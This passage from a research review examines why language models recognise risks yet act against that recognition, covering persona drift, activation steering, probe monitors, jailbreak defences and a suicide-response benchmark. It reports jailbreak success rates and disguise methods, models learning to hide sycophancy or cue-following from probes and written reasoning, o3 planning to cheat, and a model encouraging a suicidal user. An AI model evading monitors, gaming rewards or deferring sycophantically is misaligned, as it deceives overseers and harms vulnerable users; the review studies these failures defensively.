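The fraction measures how much the final vector, at the same token or a later one, changes when the vector at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens in 1,000 prompts, and $W_U$ is the model's usual conversion from a vector to scores for words. Because of the averaging, a word ranks high if the vector would generally make the model more likely to output it at some point, even if the model isn't about to output it.

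One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these word-like representations to a global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes. About 25 of the vectors were typically active at once, and they accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. A probe reads all the activations, so it could easily find information outside this small set.

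Information can also be in the workspace without affecting the task. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the name of the language was equally visible to the lens in both tasks, but it influenced only the task of naming an author.

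Other information entered the workspace only when a question required it. When Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were. This may partly explain why models recognise a danger in a separate quiz and then ignore it in a game. The quiz question may put the danger into the workspace, where the model can reason with it.

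These experiments do not show that unread information causes knowing-doing gaps. Claude wrote good Spanish and broke its lines correctly even when the workspace played no part, so the information still affected the output. Concerns about safety also appeared in the workspace while Claude was still reading a user's message, so the model does not generally keep them out of it. Being in the workspace is also not enough for information to govern the reply. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, the model continued it even as the lens showed the word "BUT".

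The best evidence that the workspace can govern behaviour comes from a training experiment. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without interruptions. Removing the newly learned concepts from the workspace undid most of the improvement.

A researcher could test the explanation on the man with the will by applying a probe and the lens to replies that ignored the risk. If the explanation is right, the probe should detect the risk, words such as "suicide" should rank low in the lens, and adding those words' vectors should change the reply. If the words rank as high as they do in good replies, the explanation fails. A low rank is weaker evidence, because the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to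 models that reuse their layers and reports that the lens can also fail because of a model's architecture.

Writing out the reasoning should also help, since it puts the recognised fact into the text, where the model can read it again. Suppressing the workspace harmed Claude's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps. But *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, found no average improvement from additional reasoning. This makes it less likely that the main problem in such conversations is a failure to read the recognised fact, unless the models used the extra reasoning for something other than the risk.

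### Drifting out of character

Before its training as an assistant, a language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the assistant is also a fictional character, which developers have left underspecified. A conversation might therefore lead the model to play a different character, such as a devoted friend who never disagrees.

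Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic's research programme. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for every role. The assistant axis is the average for the model's ordinary replies minus the average for the roles. A low position on it means the model is far from its usual character.

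They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed in character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a gradual build-up, although what users say also depends on the conversation so far.

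Work on sycophancy also suggests that the length of the context matters less than its content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long analytical text before the question slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. A conversation full of personal details increased it, even if the details belonged to someone else. The largest increase, an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, came from placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question.

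Very long sessions may be different. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models from ten organisations drifted during long coding sessions, though how much they drifted varied widely and one model hardly changed. A single message reminding the model of its role largely restored its usual manner.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether limiting the drift improves behaviour. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis $v$:

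$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position of the vector $h$. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves a vector at position 2 up by 3 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. On prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the capping strength and layers using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

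For emotional conversations, Lu and colleagues offer only case studies with simulated users. In one, the user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, withdrew from other people and finally wrote of leaving the world behind, which the model encouraged. With capping, the model treated the same messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues write that the uncapped model had failed to recognise an emergency. If they are right, the drift stopped the model from recognising the emergency, and the case is not a knowing-doing gap. Either of two tests could settle the matter, but they did not probe the model for signs of recognition at that point or ask it about the messages separately.

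If drift causes a gap, the model should reply worse to a message late in an emotional conversation than to the same message on its own, while still recognising the risk in both cases. Capping should then repair the reply. Drift can't explain gaps in a model's first reply to a plain question, which include most of the cases involving trivia and harmful requests. In *DistressBench*, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single messages. But nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and models got no credit for help they offered before the final reply. Rein and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

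### A different standard

Finally, the model may have acted on what it recognised, but by following a bad rule. It might register the man's distress and conclude that the kindest response is to help with the will without alarming him. A clinician would probably call this a failure, but the reply would be consistent with the model's own rule.

People disagree about some of these standards too. Clinicians agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a reply in *DistressBench* had identified the crisis, the lowest agreement on any of seven dimensions. The benchmark had not specified whether a reply must name the distress or may show understanding through its tone and content. The choice of standard also affects the size of the measured gap. Models missed at least one recommended step toward getting help in 35.3% of the conversations in which they met every criterion for recognising a crisis, but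 in most of those they had offered some other route to human help.

A standard that sounds sensible can also lead to bad replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, including empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised one of these values than when the instructions played it down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. A model trained this way might validate a harmful plan because it has learned to treat validation as support.

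This explanation overlaps with the one about rewards, since a model would acquire its standard in training. But a model whose training changed only its replies should still criticise a bad reply when asked to assess one, while a model whose standard also changed should approve of it. o3 disapproved of its own plan to cheat when METR asked about it, so a different standard is an unlikely explanation there. Approval is harder to interpret, because models that prefer their own crisis replies, as some do, may simply favour text that resembles their own. A fairer test would have the model rank its own reply among replies from other sources, first by its own standard and then by a written clinical one. If it ranks that reply low both times, a different standard does not explain why the model wrote it.

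| Explanation | Predicted signature | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging and writing are separate skills** | The model picks the better reply from a list but can't write it, and the gap grows with the difficulty of the reply. | Train the model to write what it judges to be good, or have it write several replies and choose. |
| **Training rewarded something else** | Recognition stays the same across training stages while the replies change in the rewarded direction. | Correct the example conversations and the comparisons, including those that other models produce. |
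| **The reply does not draw on the information** | A probe detects the risk, the Jacobian lens does not, and adding the concept to the workspace changes the reply. | Have the model state what it has recognised before it replies, or train it to reflect on such cases. |
| **The conversation moved the model out of character** | The same message gets a worse reply in an emotional conversation than on its own, though the model recognises the risk in both. | Limit the drift, or remind the model of its role. |
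| **The model applies a different standard** | The model approves of its reply by its own standard and criticises it by a clinical one. | Agree on what a good reply is, state it explicitly and train the model on it. |

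## Can a model's own recognition be used to correct it?

If a model already recognizes that a user is wrong or that a request is harmful, a developer may only need to make its reply depend on that recognition, without teaching it anything new. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the model's activations as it writes, using a probe to redirect the conversation, telling the model to judge a message before answering it, and training its answers to match its judgements.

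### Pushing the activations

In the medical triage study, steering corrected only a minority of the hazards that Qwen had missed. Steering has done somewhat better against sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer questions from TruthfulQA. A simulated user then expressed doubt without proposing another answer, and the model answered again. The paper's sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model replaced with wrong ones. If a correct first answer counts as recognition, this is a conditional gap rate.

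To choose where to steer, the researchers collected conversations in which the model gave in and others in which it held firm. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head to tell the two apart, and ranked the heads by how accurate their probes were on validation examples. While the model generated text, they changed the output $h$ of each top-ranked head to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

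where $w$ holds the probe's weights, $\sigma$ is a scale factor and $\alpha$ is the strength. The direction $w$ points toward giving in, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from it. They tried many combinations of strength and number of heads.

| | Gemma 3 4B: sycophancy rate | Gemma 3 4B: second answers correct | Llama 3.2 3B: sycophancy rate | Llama 3.2 3B: second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
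| **Unmodified** | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| **Told to stay truthful** | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| **Heads pushed in a random direction** | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| **Heads steered** | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

Steering halved Llama's sycophancy rate and hardly changed the accuracy of its first answers. The result for Gemma is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of Gemma's gain on second answers came from correcting wrong first answers.

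A probe's accuracy poorly predicted where steering would work. One probe on Gemma's residual stream was right 99.6% of the time, but steering the residual stream left the sycophancy rate at 41.2%. Some probes may have detected mainly an apology, because the example conversations included the model's second reply, and replies in which the model gave in often began with one. One steered reply from Gemma still apologised to the user, then repeated the correct answer.

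This method also probably doesn't use the model's recognition of the right answer. Genadi and colleagues compared their direction with one that earlier researchers had found for truthfulness. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate, but Gemma still gave up correct answers about as often as before. Genadi and colleagues' successful intervention seems to have weakened the tendency to give in without strengthening any signal of what was true.

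*Self-Guard* (2026) reports that a reminder to be safe can make a reasoning model aware of a risk without making it refuse. The method finds the direction that the reminder adds to the model's activations and strengthens that direction. The paper reports that this makes the model's refusals match its awareness of risk more closely.

### Reading the signal and redirecting the conversation

A developer can also use a probe as a monitor, without changing the activations. The probe scores each message as the model reads it. If the score passes a cut-off, other software can block the reply, add an instruction, or pass the conversation to another model or a person. This works even if the model never uses the signal, so it doesn't depend on whether decodable information counts as knowledge.

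Cheng and colleagues' probe for tool use drew on the model's own recognition to correct it, and it cut errors considerably on new arithmetic problems. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness guard was less reliable on real users' messages, and its Llama 2 version flagged most of the safe ones as harmful.

Even a much better detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. A detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other users unflagged (its specificity). For every million users, the results would be:

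| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **At risk (1,500 users)** | 1,425 | 75 |
| **Not at risk (998,500 users)** | 49,925 | 948,575 |

Only 1,425 of the 51,350 alerts are right, or 2.8%. In general, the share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of users at risk. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector could flag only about one in 700 of the users who are not at risk. With the error rates of the Llama 2 guard, 0.17% of alerts would be right, which is barely better than choosing users at random.

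The example assumes one decision per user per week. If the 5% false-alarm rate applied to each message and the errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one alert.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the 51,350 flagged users, would keep 1,354 of the correct alerts and 2,496 of the false ones. About 35% of the remaining alerts would be right, though the two checks together would miss 146 people at risk. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both might wrongly flag a message about a suicide in a novel.

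How much false alarms matter depends on what an alert does. Calling the police on 50,000 people who are not at risk would do serious harm. Adding an instruction that makes the model read the message more carefully would do much less harm, so it may be acceptable even if few alerts are correct.

### Judging first and answering second

The simplest correction is to add instructions to the prompt. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found that Qwen 2.5 7B correctly judged 84% of 500 disguised harmful requests when asked whether they were harmful, but resisted only 8% when it had to respond to them. Their method, SAGE, adds two sets of instructions to every user message. The first tells the model to check whether the content is harmful in itself, and whether a harmless-looking task, such as completing a story or a program, hides a harmful one. The second tells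 it to refuse and explain why if it finds harm, and otherwise to help.

With the method, the average success rate across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 74% to 5% for Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 57% to 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method took 4 to 7 seconds per request, which was faster than four of the five other defences in the comparison. Accuracy on mathematics and exam questions fell only slightly, and general ratings of reply quality fell by 0.12 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. These tests contain mostly ordinary questions, so they are weak evidence of how the method affects harmless requests that sound dangerous.

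The researchers also removed each set of instructions in turn and tested the models on two of the strongest jailbreaks.

| Attack success rate | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| **Told how to respond, but not how to judge** | 84% | 28% | 35% |
| **Told how to judge, but not how to respond** | 87% | 58% | 15% |
| **Both** | 0% | 0% | 2% |

These attack success rates can overstate how often an attack worked, because they count every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Telling Gemma to judge a request barely changed the rates unless it was also told what to do with the verdict. But on one of the two jailbreaks, Gemma with only the judging instructions had an attack success rate of 86% and an average harm score of 1.16, on a scale where 1 is completely harmless, so many of the replies counted as successes evidently gave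 the attacker nothing useful.

SAGE doesn't require the model to write out its judgement, so an observer can't confirm that the model judged the request before answering. Ding, Kuang and colleagues looked for evidence in the activations at the last token of the prompt. Jailbreaks moved these activations toward those of harmless requests, and an instruction to judge moved them back toward those of plainly harmful ones. The instruction may have made the model recognise harm it would otherwise have missed, rather than act on harm it had already registered. However, Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt can reflect whether a model is about to refuse more than whether it has registered harm, so the shift may show only that the model was about to refuse.

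A similar gap appears when a question contains a mistake. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user reports that a classifier tested on balanced data has 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall, and asks for another statistic. These figures can't all be true, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 calculated the statistic anyway, but it explained the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

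The researchers collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from students and tested four models on 1,000 of them. The table shows how often the models pointed out the fault.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer or explain why it can't | Asked whether there is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
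| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

Every question in this test was faulty, so the last column may overstate how well the models recognise faults. A mild hint closes only part of the gap (middle column).

Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen to choose for itself whether to answer a question or diagnose it. They had Qwen do both for each training question, then trained it to reproduce both outputs, each after a marker labeling it as an answer or a diagnosis. With no hint in the prompt, the trained model pointed out the fault in 67.8% of the test questions, up from 10.8%. Its scores on two sets of valid questions fell by about one point or less.

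The model may have learned to diagnose questions because they are in the style of this collection, rather than because it has found a fault in them. Each question appeared in training with both markers, with a weight of 1 on the diagnosis and 0.6 on the answer. So the loss for the marker is lowest when the model gives the diagnosis marker a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%, on all such questions.

A version trained on GPT-4's outputs chose the diagnosis marker for 54.1% of the faulty questions, but also for 32.1% and 19.9% of the questions in the two valid sets. It still answered most of the valid questions it had marked. This avoided many false objections, but it also means the marker often didn't determine what the model did next.

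### Training answers to follow judgements

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on SAGE, built the judgement into training in *SDGO*. A model writes eight replies to each prompt, then judges the request and each reply. Its verdicts set the rewards for reinforcement learning.

| Model's verdict on the request | Model's verdict on its reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 |
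| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether the reply suits the request. If a safe reply does not suit the request, its reward changes sign, so refusing a question that the model considers harmless gets a reward of −0.5. Training took three rounds of 2,000 prompts, which included harmless requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 62% of the test requests after judging them harmful in a separate prompt. Based on the other published percentages, it had judged about 75% of the requests harmful, so it gave harmful answers to about 83% of the requests it had judged harmful. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. After training, neither model gave a harmful answer to any of the test requests.

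A further experiment shows that better judgement alone isn't enough to stop attacks. The researchers trained the original Qwen only to recognise harmful requests, using verdicts from a Claude model. On a second set of requests, the success rate of attacks fell only from 51% to 46%. When they gave the same training to the version that had already learned to follow its own judgements, the rate fell from 3% to 0%. This fits with the idea that the earlier training had linked the model's judgements to its replies, though a starting rate of 3% left little room to improve.

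The drawback was that both models refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 6% to 10%, and Qwen's from 2% to 6%. The reward may contribute to this, because a model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one earns the full +1 for refusing it.

Consistency training teaches a model to reply to a prompt the same way whether or not the prompt also contains a user's opinion or a jailbreak. The model's reply to the plain prompt serves as the standard, so the method needs no explicit verdict. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One trains the model to write the same words for both prompts, and the other trains it to produce similar activations at the tokens that end both prompts.

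The jailbreak experiments used only requests that the model refused when worded plainly but answered when disguised. Separate-prompt tests count such cases as knowing-doing gaps. Training on words cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on words and 38.1% after training on activations. But the model trained on words answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the one trained on activations answered 88.3%. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

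The method assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. If it doesn't, the training can make it consistently wrong.

### When training hides the signal

A developer could also penalise the model during training whenever a probe detects sycophancy or deception. Irpan and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which lowers the reward for replies that a probe scores as sycophantic. This training could change the signal the probe detects without changing the behaviour.

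A penalty on the probe's score could teach the model to hold firm against a mistaken user, but it could equally teach the model to give in undetected. For example, two numbers in the model's activations, $a$ and $b$, might both be 3 when it is about to give in. If the later layers make the model give in whenever $a + b$ is at least 6, and the probe reads only $a$, the model could learn to set $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 6. It would still give in, but the developer could no longer use the probe to notice, and might mistake the low score for success. If other rewards still favour agreement, this change may be easier to learn than holding firm.

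The closest experimental evidence comes from written reasoning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to ignore an argument for a wrong answer that the user claimed to have read somewhere. After being trained to reproduce the replies they gave when the prompt left out the argument, the models followed it less often. But when they still switched to the suggested answer, they mentioned the argument much less often than before. The replies they were trained to reproduce never mention the argument, so the training penalised mentioning it as well as following it.

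Chance may also help explain the drop. The test questions were very hard, and a model that guesses will sometimes switch answers by chance. If training removes switches that the argument caused, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, and in those cases a model would not be expected to mention the argument. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers' alternative method reduced switching in Llama about as much on kinds of cue it had not trained on, without significantly reducing how often the model mentioned those cues.

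That method rewards only the final answer. For each question, it compares how often the model picks the suggested option with the cue ($p$) and without it ($p_{\text{ref}}$), and gives each reply to the prompt with the cue a reward of

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the reply picks the suggested option and 0 if not. If a model picks it 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, a reply that picks it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply earns +0.14. The reward disappears once the two rates are equal, and it never depends on whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Even so, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the argument it was trained on less often afterwards. Imran and colleagues also cite research in which training only on outputs made the reasoning look safer.

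Neither of these studies trained a model against a probe, but Irpan and colleagues found that two training methods can both reduce sycophancy while affecting a model's activations differently. Training Gemma 3 4B on words moved its activations for prompts with and without the user's opinion further apart, while training it on activations kept them close together. A probe built before training may therefore no longer measure the same thing afterwards. It is safer to keep the probe out of the training, check the behaviour directly, and fit a new probe to the trained model before using that probe as a monitor.

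### Which corrections work on new material?

Two of the studies report failure rates on material their methods had not been tuned on. In the steering study, a failure is a correct answer that the model abandoned, and in the self-judgement training study, it is a successful jailbreak.

| Method and model | New material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering, Gemma 3 4B** | MMLU exam questions | 52.0% | 44.4% |
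| **Steering, Gemma 3 4B** | ARC science questions | 52.4% | 51.5% |
| **Steering, Llama 3.2 3B** | MMLU exam questions | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| **Steering, Llama 3.2 3B** | ARC science questions | 53.4% | 46.7% |
| **Self-judgement training, Qwen 2.5 7B** | New requests, new kind of jailbreak (PAIR) | 32% | 4% |
| **Self-judgement training, Qwen 2.5 7B** | New requests, new kind of jailbreak (GPTFuzzer) | 20% | 0% |

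On new material, the benefit of steering mostly shrank. On the MMLU questions, telling Llama to stay truthful worked as well as steering, with a rate of 58.3%. Self-judgement training kept nearly all of its benefit, so it is the best supported of these methods on new material. But its tests used existing kinds of jailbreak, and an attacker who studied the trained model might find others.

Consistency training gave mixed results. Irpan and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions, and the models resisted users' wrong suggestions on a fourth set, but these suggestions were of the same kind as those in training. Imran and colleagues trained two models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. Training on whole replies made Llama switch answers less often. It did not improve gpt-oss-20b on average, and it made that model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its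 own earlier turn. Rewarding only the final answer reduced switching in both models.

SAGE involves no training and worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two rewordings of its instructions did about as well as the original. It checks for harmful tasks inside harmless ones, which is how many known jailbreaks work, so a new kind of jailbreak might get past it. The training on faulty questions has the least support, because its test questions came from the same collection as its training questions.

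In all of these tests, once the model had recognised the problem, it only had to refuse, keep its answer or point out a mistake. A reply to someone at risk of suicide has to do more.

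## What do models do after recognising suicide risk?

Suicide-prevention guidance advises helpers to acknowledge a person's distress, stay engaged and connect them with support. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide does none of this, and a warm reply that doesn't suggest anyone to contact does only part of it. Researchers therefore have to assess what a reply offers as well as what it avoids.

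### Scoring replies against clinicians' criteria

The most detailed test is DistressBench, which Rein and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including grief, psychosis, suicide planning and the period after an attempt. Only a model's last reply in each conversation counted towards its score.

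For every conversation, a clinician settled on 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply, which makes 6,901 in all. One criterion might require the number of the US crisis line, and another might require the reply to acknowledge the user's pain without agreeing that the situation is hopeless. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians kept only 531 of its 4,613 criteria unchanged and added 1,731 of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score of a reply is

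$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a clinician gives a weight of 10 to recognising the crisis, 5 to showing warmth and 15 to naming a crisis line. A reply that does the first two but not the third scores 15/30, or 50%.

Three language models judged the replies on every criterion, and the majority verdict was used. As a check, three clinicians labelled replies to 75 of the conversations. The panel of models agreed with the individual clinicians somewhat more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. A second panel of three other models scored the replies 4.5 points lower on average but ranked the tested models in almost the same order.

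Rein and colleagues ran each of the 25 models three times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, the median model scored 71.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. The clinicians' example replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had access to the criteria and the models did not. The table gives scores for each kind of criterion, with the best model chosen separately in each row.

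| What the criteria require | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| **Saying that the chatbot can't replace professional care** | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| **Practical steps to reduce the distress** | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| **Suitable sources of help** | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| **Recognising the distress and its type** | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| **Compassion** | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| **No harmful suggestions** | 94.5% | 97.0% |
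| **No shaming or condescension** | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models did best when they only had to avoid doing something. Their average scores were about the same however urgent the danger was, at 70.5% when the user only had suicidal thoughts, 70.0% when the user was planning to act on them and 71.9% when the user was already doing so.

The first row exaggerates the models' shortcomings, because the drafting software put a disclaimer criterion in every list. Clinicians usually kept it but gave it little weight, and removing it raises scores by at most 3.9 points. Muse Spark 1.2 may also lead partly because its replies are long, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all models. Adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh, though the adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan or a list of services takes extra words.

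### What is missing after a crisis is recognised

A reply could meet every criterion for recognising the distress and still fail at least one about sources of help. The share that did so is the conditional gap rate:

$$G = \frac{\text{recognised, with a help criterion failed}}{\text{all recognised}} = \frac{12{,}824}{36{,}337} = 35.3\%$$

The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model, which recognised the crisis in 1,786 runs of a conversation, and 69.6% for the weakest, which recognised it in 322. Rein and colleagues report that the same pattern appears in *Benchmarking the safety of general-purpose large language models for suicide risk detection and response*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Bentley and colleagues (2026) that used different conversations, criteria and judges.

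The recognition and the omission appear in the same reply, so a change of prompt can't explain the gap. But if a model detected the danger without showing it in the reply, the benchmark counts that as a failure to recognise it. The benchmark did not examine activations, so its results can't show how often that happened.

The measured rate doesn't depend much on who judges the replies or how long they are. In the conversations that clinicians labelled, the rate was 38.0% by their labels and 38.6% by the panel's. By length, the rate was 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest quarter.

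The gap depends on a strict definition of failure, since missing one criterion is enough to fail. For example, a clinician may have asked for a specific service, while the model only suggested talking to a therapist. To see what help the models had offered, Rein and colleagues randomly sampled 200 of the gap conversations. A language model coded them, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 20.

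| Help offered in the 200 conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| **Some route to human help, at any point** | 94.5% |
| **Some route to human help, in the final reply** | 82.0% |
| **A crisis line or emergency service, at any point** | 77.0% |
| **A crisis line or emergency service, in the final reply** | 58.5% |
| **No route adequate to the risk** | 8.0% |
| **No route at all** | 5.5% |

If these shares hold for all the gap conversations, the models offered no route to human help in about 1.9% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis, and no adequate route in about 2.8%. These were the most serious failures. In most of the 35.3%, the models gave advice that was incomplete or too general.

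Part of it also comes from scoring only the last reply. In 25 of the 120 sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested a source of help earlier and did not repeat it. Someone who received a crisis line's number two messages ago may not need it again, although a reminder could help if the danger has grown. If earlier replies had counted, another 13.5% of criteria would have been met.

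A clinician might still send a reply that misses a criterion. Clinicians also said whether they would send each of 492 replies. By their own labels, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria and the others met 58.2%. They hardly agreed on which replies to send, so the score is at best a rough guide to a clinician's overall judgement.

### Do models think the missing step is needed?

Rein and colleagues tested whether models share the clinicians' standard, using 3,922 criteria that 22 of the models had failed. They showed each model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, without saying who wrote either, and asked which was better to send. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

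The researchers weighted each failure by the importance of its criterion. Cases where the model correctly identified the reply that met the criterion but didn't choose it as the better message made up 85.0% of the total weight of the failures. Cases where it couldn't identify which reply met the criterion made up 4.1%. In the remaining 11% or so, the model preferred the clinician's reply to its own.

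The 85.0% covers all seven kinds of criteria, whether or not the model had recognised the crisis, so it is not a share of the 35.3% gap. But the models' explanations suggest that a similar disagreement underlies the gap. The models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations about sources of help, compared with 5.3% of those about compassion.

Some of this preference had little to do with the missing step. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, the models chose the alternative 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%. Something about the clinicians' style evidently counted against their replies, so the 85.0% is probably too high. Length also had some effect, but it can't account for most of the result, because the models still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two replies were within 20% of each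 other in length.

These results fit the explanation that models apply a different standard, rather than failing to act on what they recognise. But the test compares finished replies, so it can't rule out that a model left the step out for another reason and approved of the result later. It also doesn't show whether the clinician or the model was right in any particular conversation.

A smaller experiment found something closer to a knowing-doing gap. The researchers took 300 conversations in which a model had preferred the clinician's reply and had named what its own reply lacked. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write the reply it would now send. The new reply met the missed criterion only 53.2% of the time, which suggests that writing an adequate reply takes some skill beyond recognising what it needs.

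### Telling a model what it is reading

If poor replies came only from a failure to recognise suicide risk, telling the model about the risk should improve them. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and three collections of social media posts, the largest of which held 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Each model replied to every post four times, once with no extra information, once with labels describing the post, once with a protocol written in consultation with clinicians, and once with both.

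GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, checked the replies for 29 possible faults, including ignoring what the person had said, stigmatising them, giving inaccurate information, agreeing uncritically and claiming too much certainty. The paper measures risk as the share of replies with at least one fault. On the Reddit posts, the labels significantly raised this share in four of the eight models and did not significantly lower it in any.

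| Model | No extra information | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

The labels also made models less likely to refuse. Llama refused or otherwise failed to engage with 12.9% of the posts without the labels and 1.2% with them. A refusal contains little that could be inaccurate or overconfident, so some of the rise in faults may come from models answering more often. This can't explain the result for Gemma, which almost never refused even without the labels. Suppressing refusal directly did not make replies safer either.

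The labels changed the kinds of fault in Gemma's replies. On posts from X that annotators had marked as self-harm, adding the labels reduced the share of replies that ignored part of the message, from 11.9% to 6.2%, but raised the share with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these inaccurate replies recommended unreliable or irrelevant sources of support, and others urged a more drastic response than the post called for. Gemma responded to the labels, but often in the wrong way, similar to the models managing stock that identified a problem and then ordered the wrong amount.

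The protocol told models how to respond at three levels of concern:

| Level | Main instructions |
|---|---|
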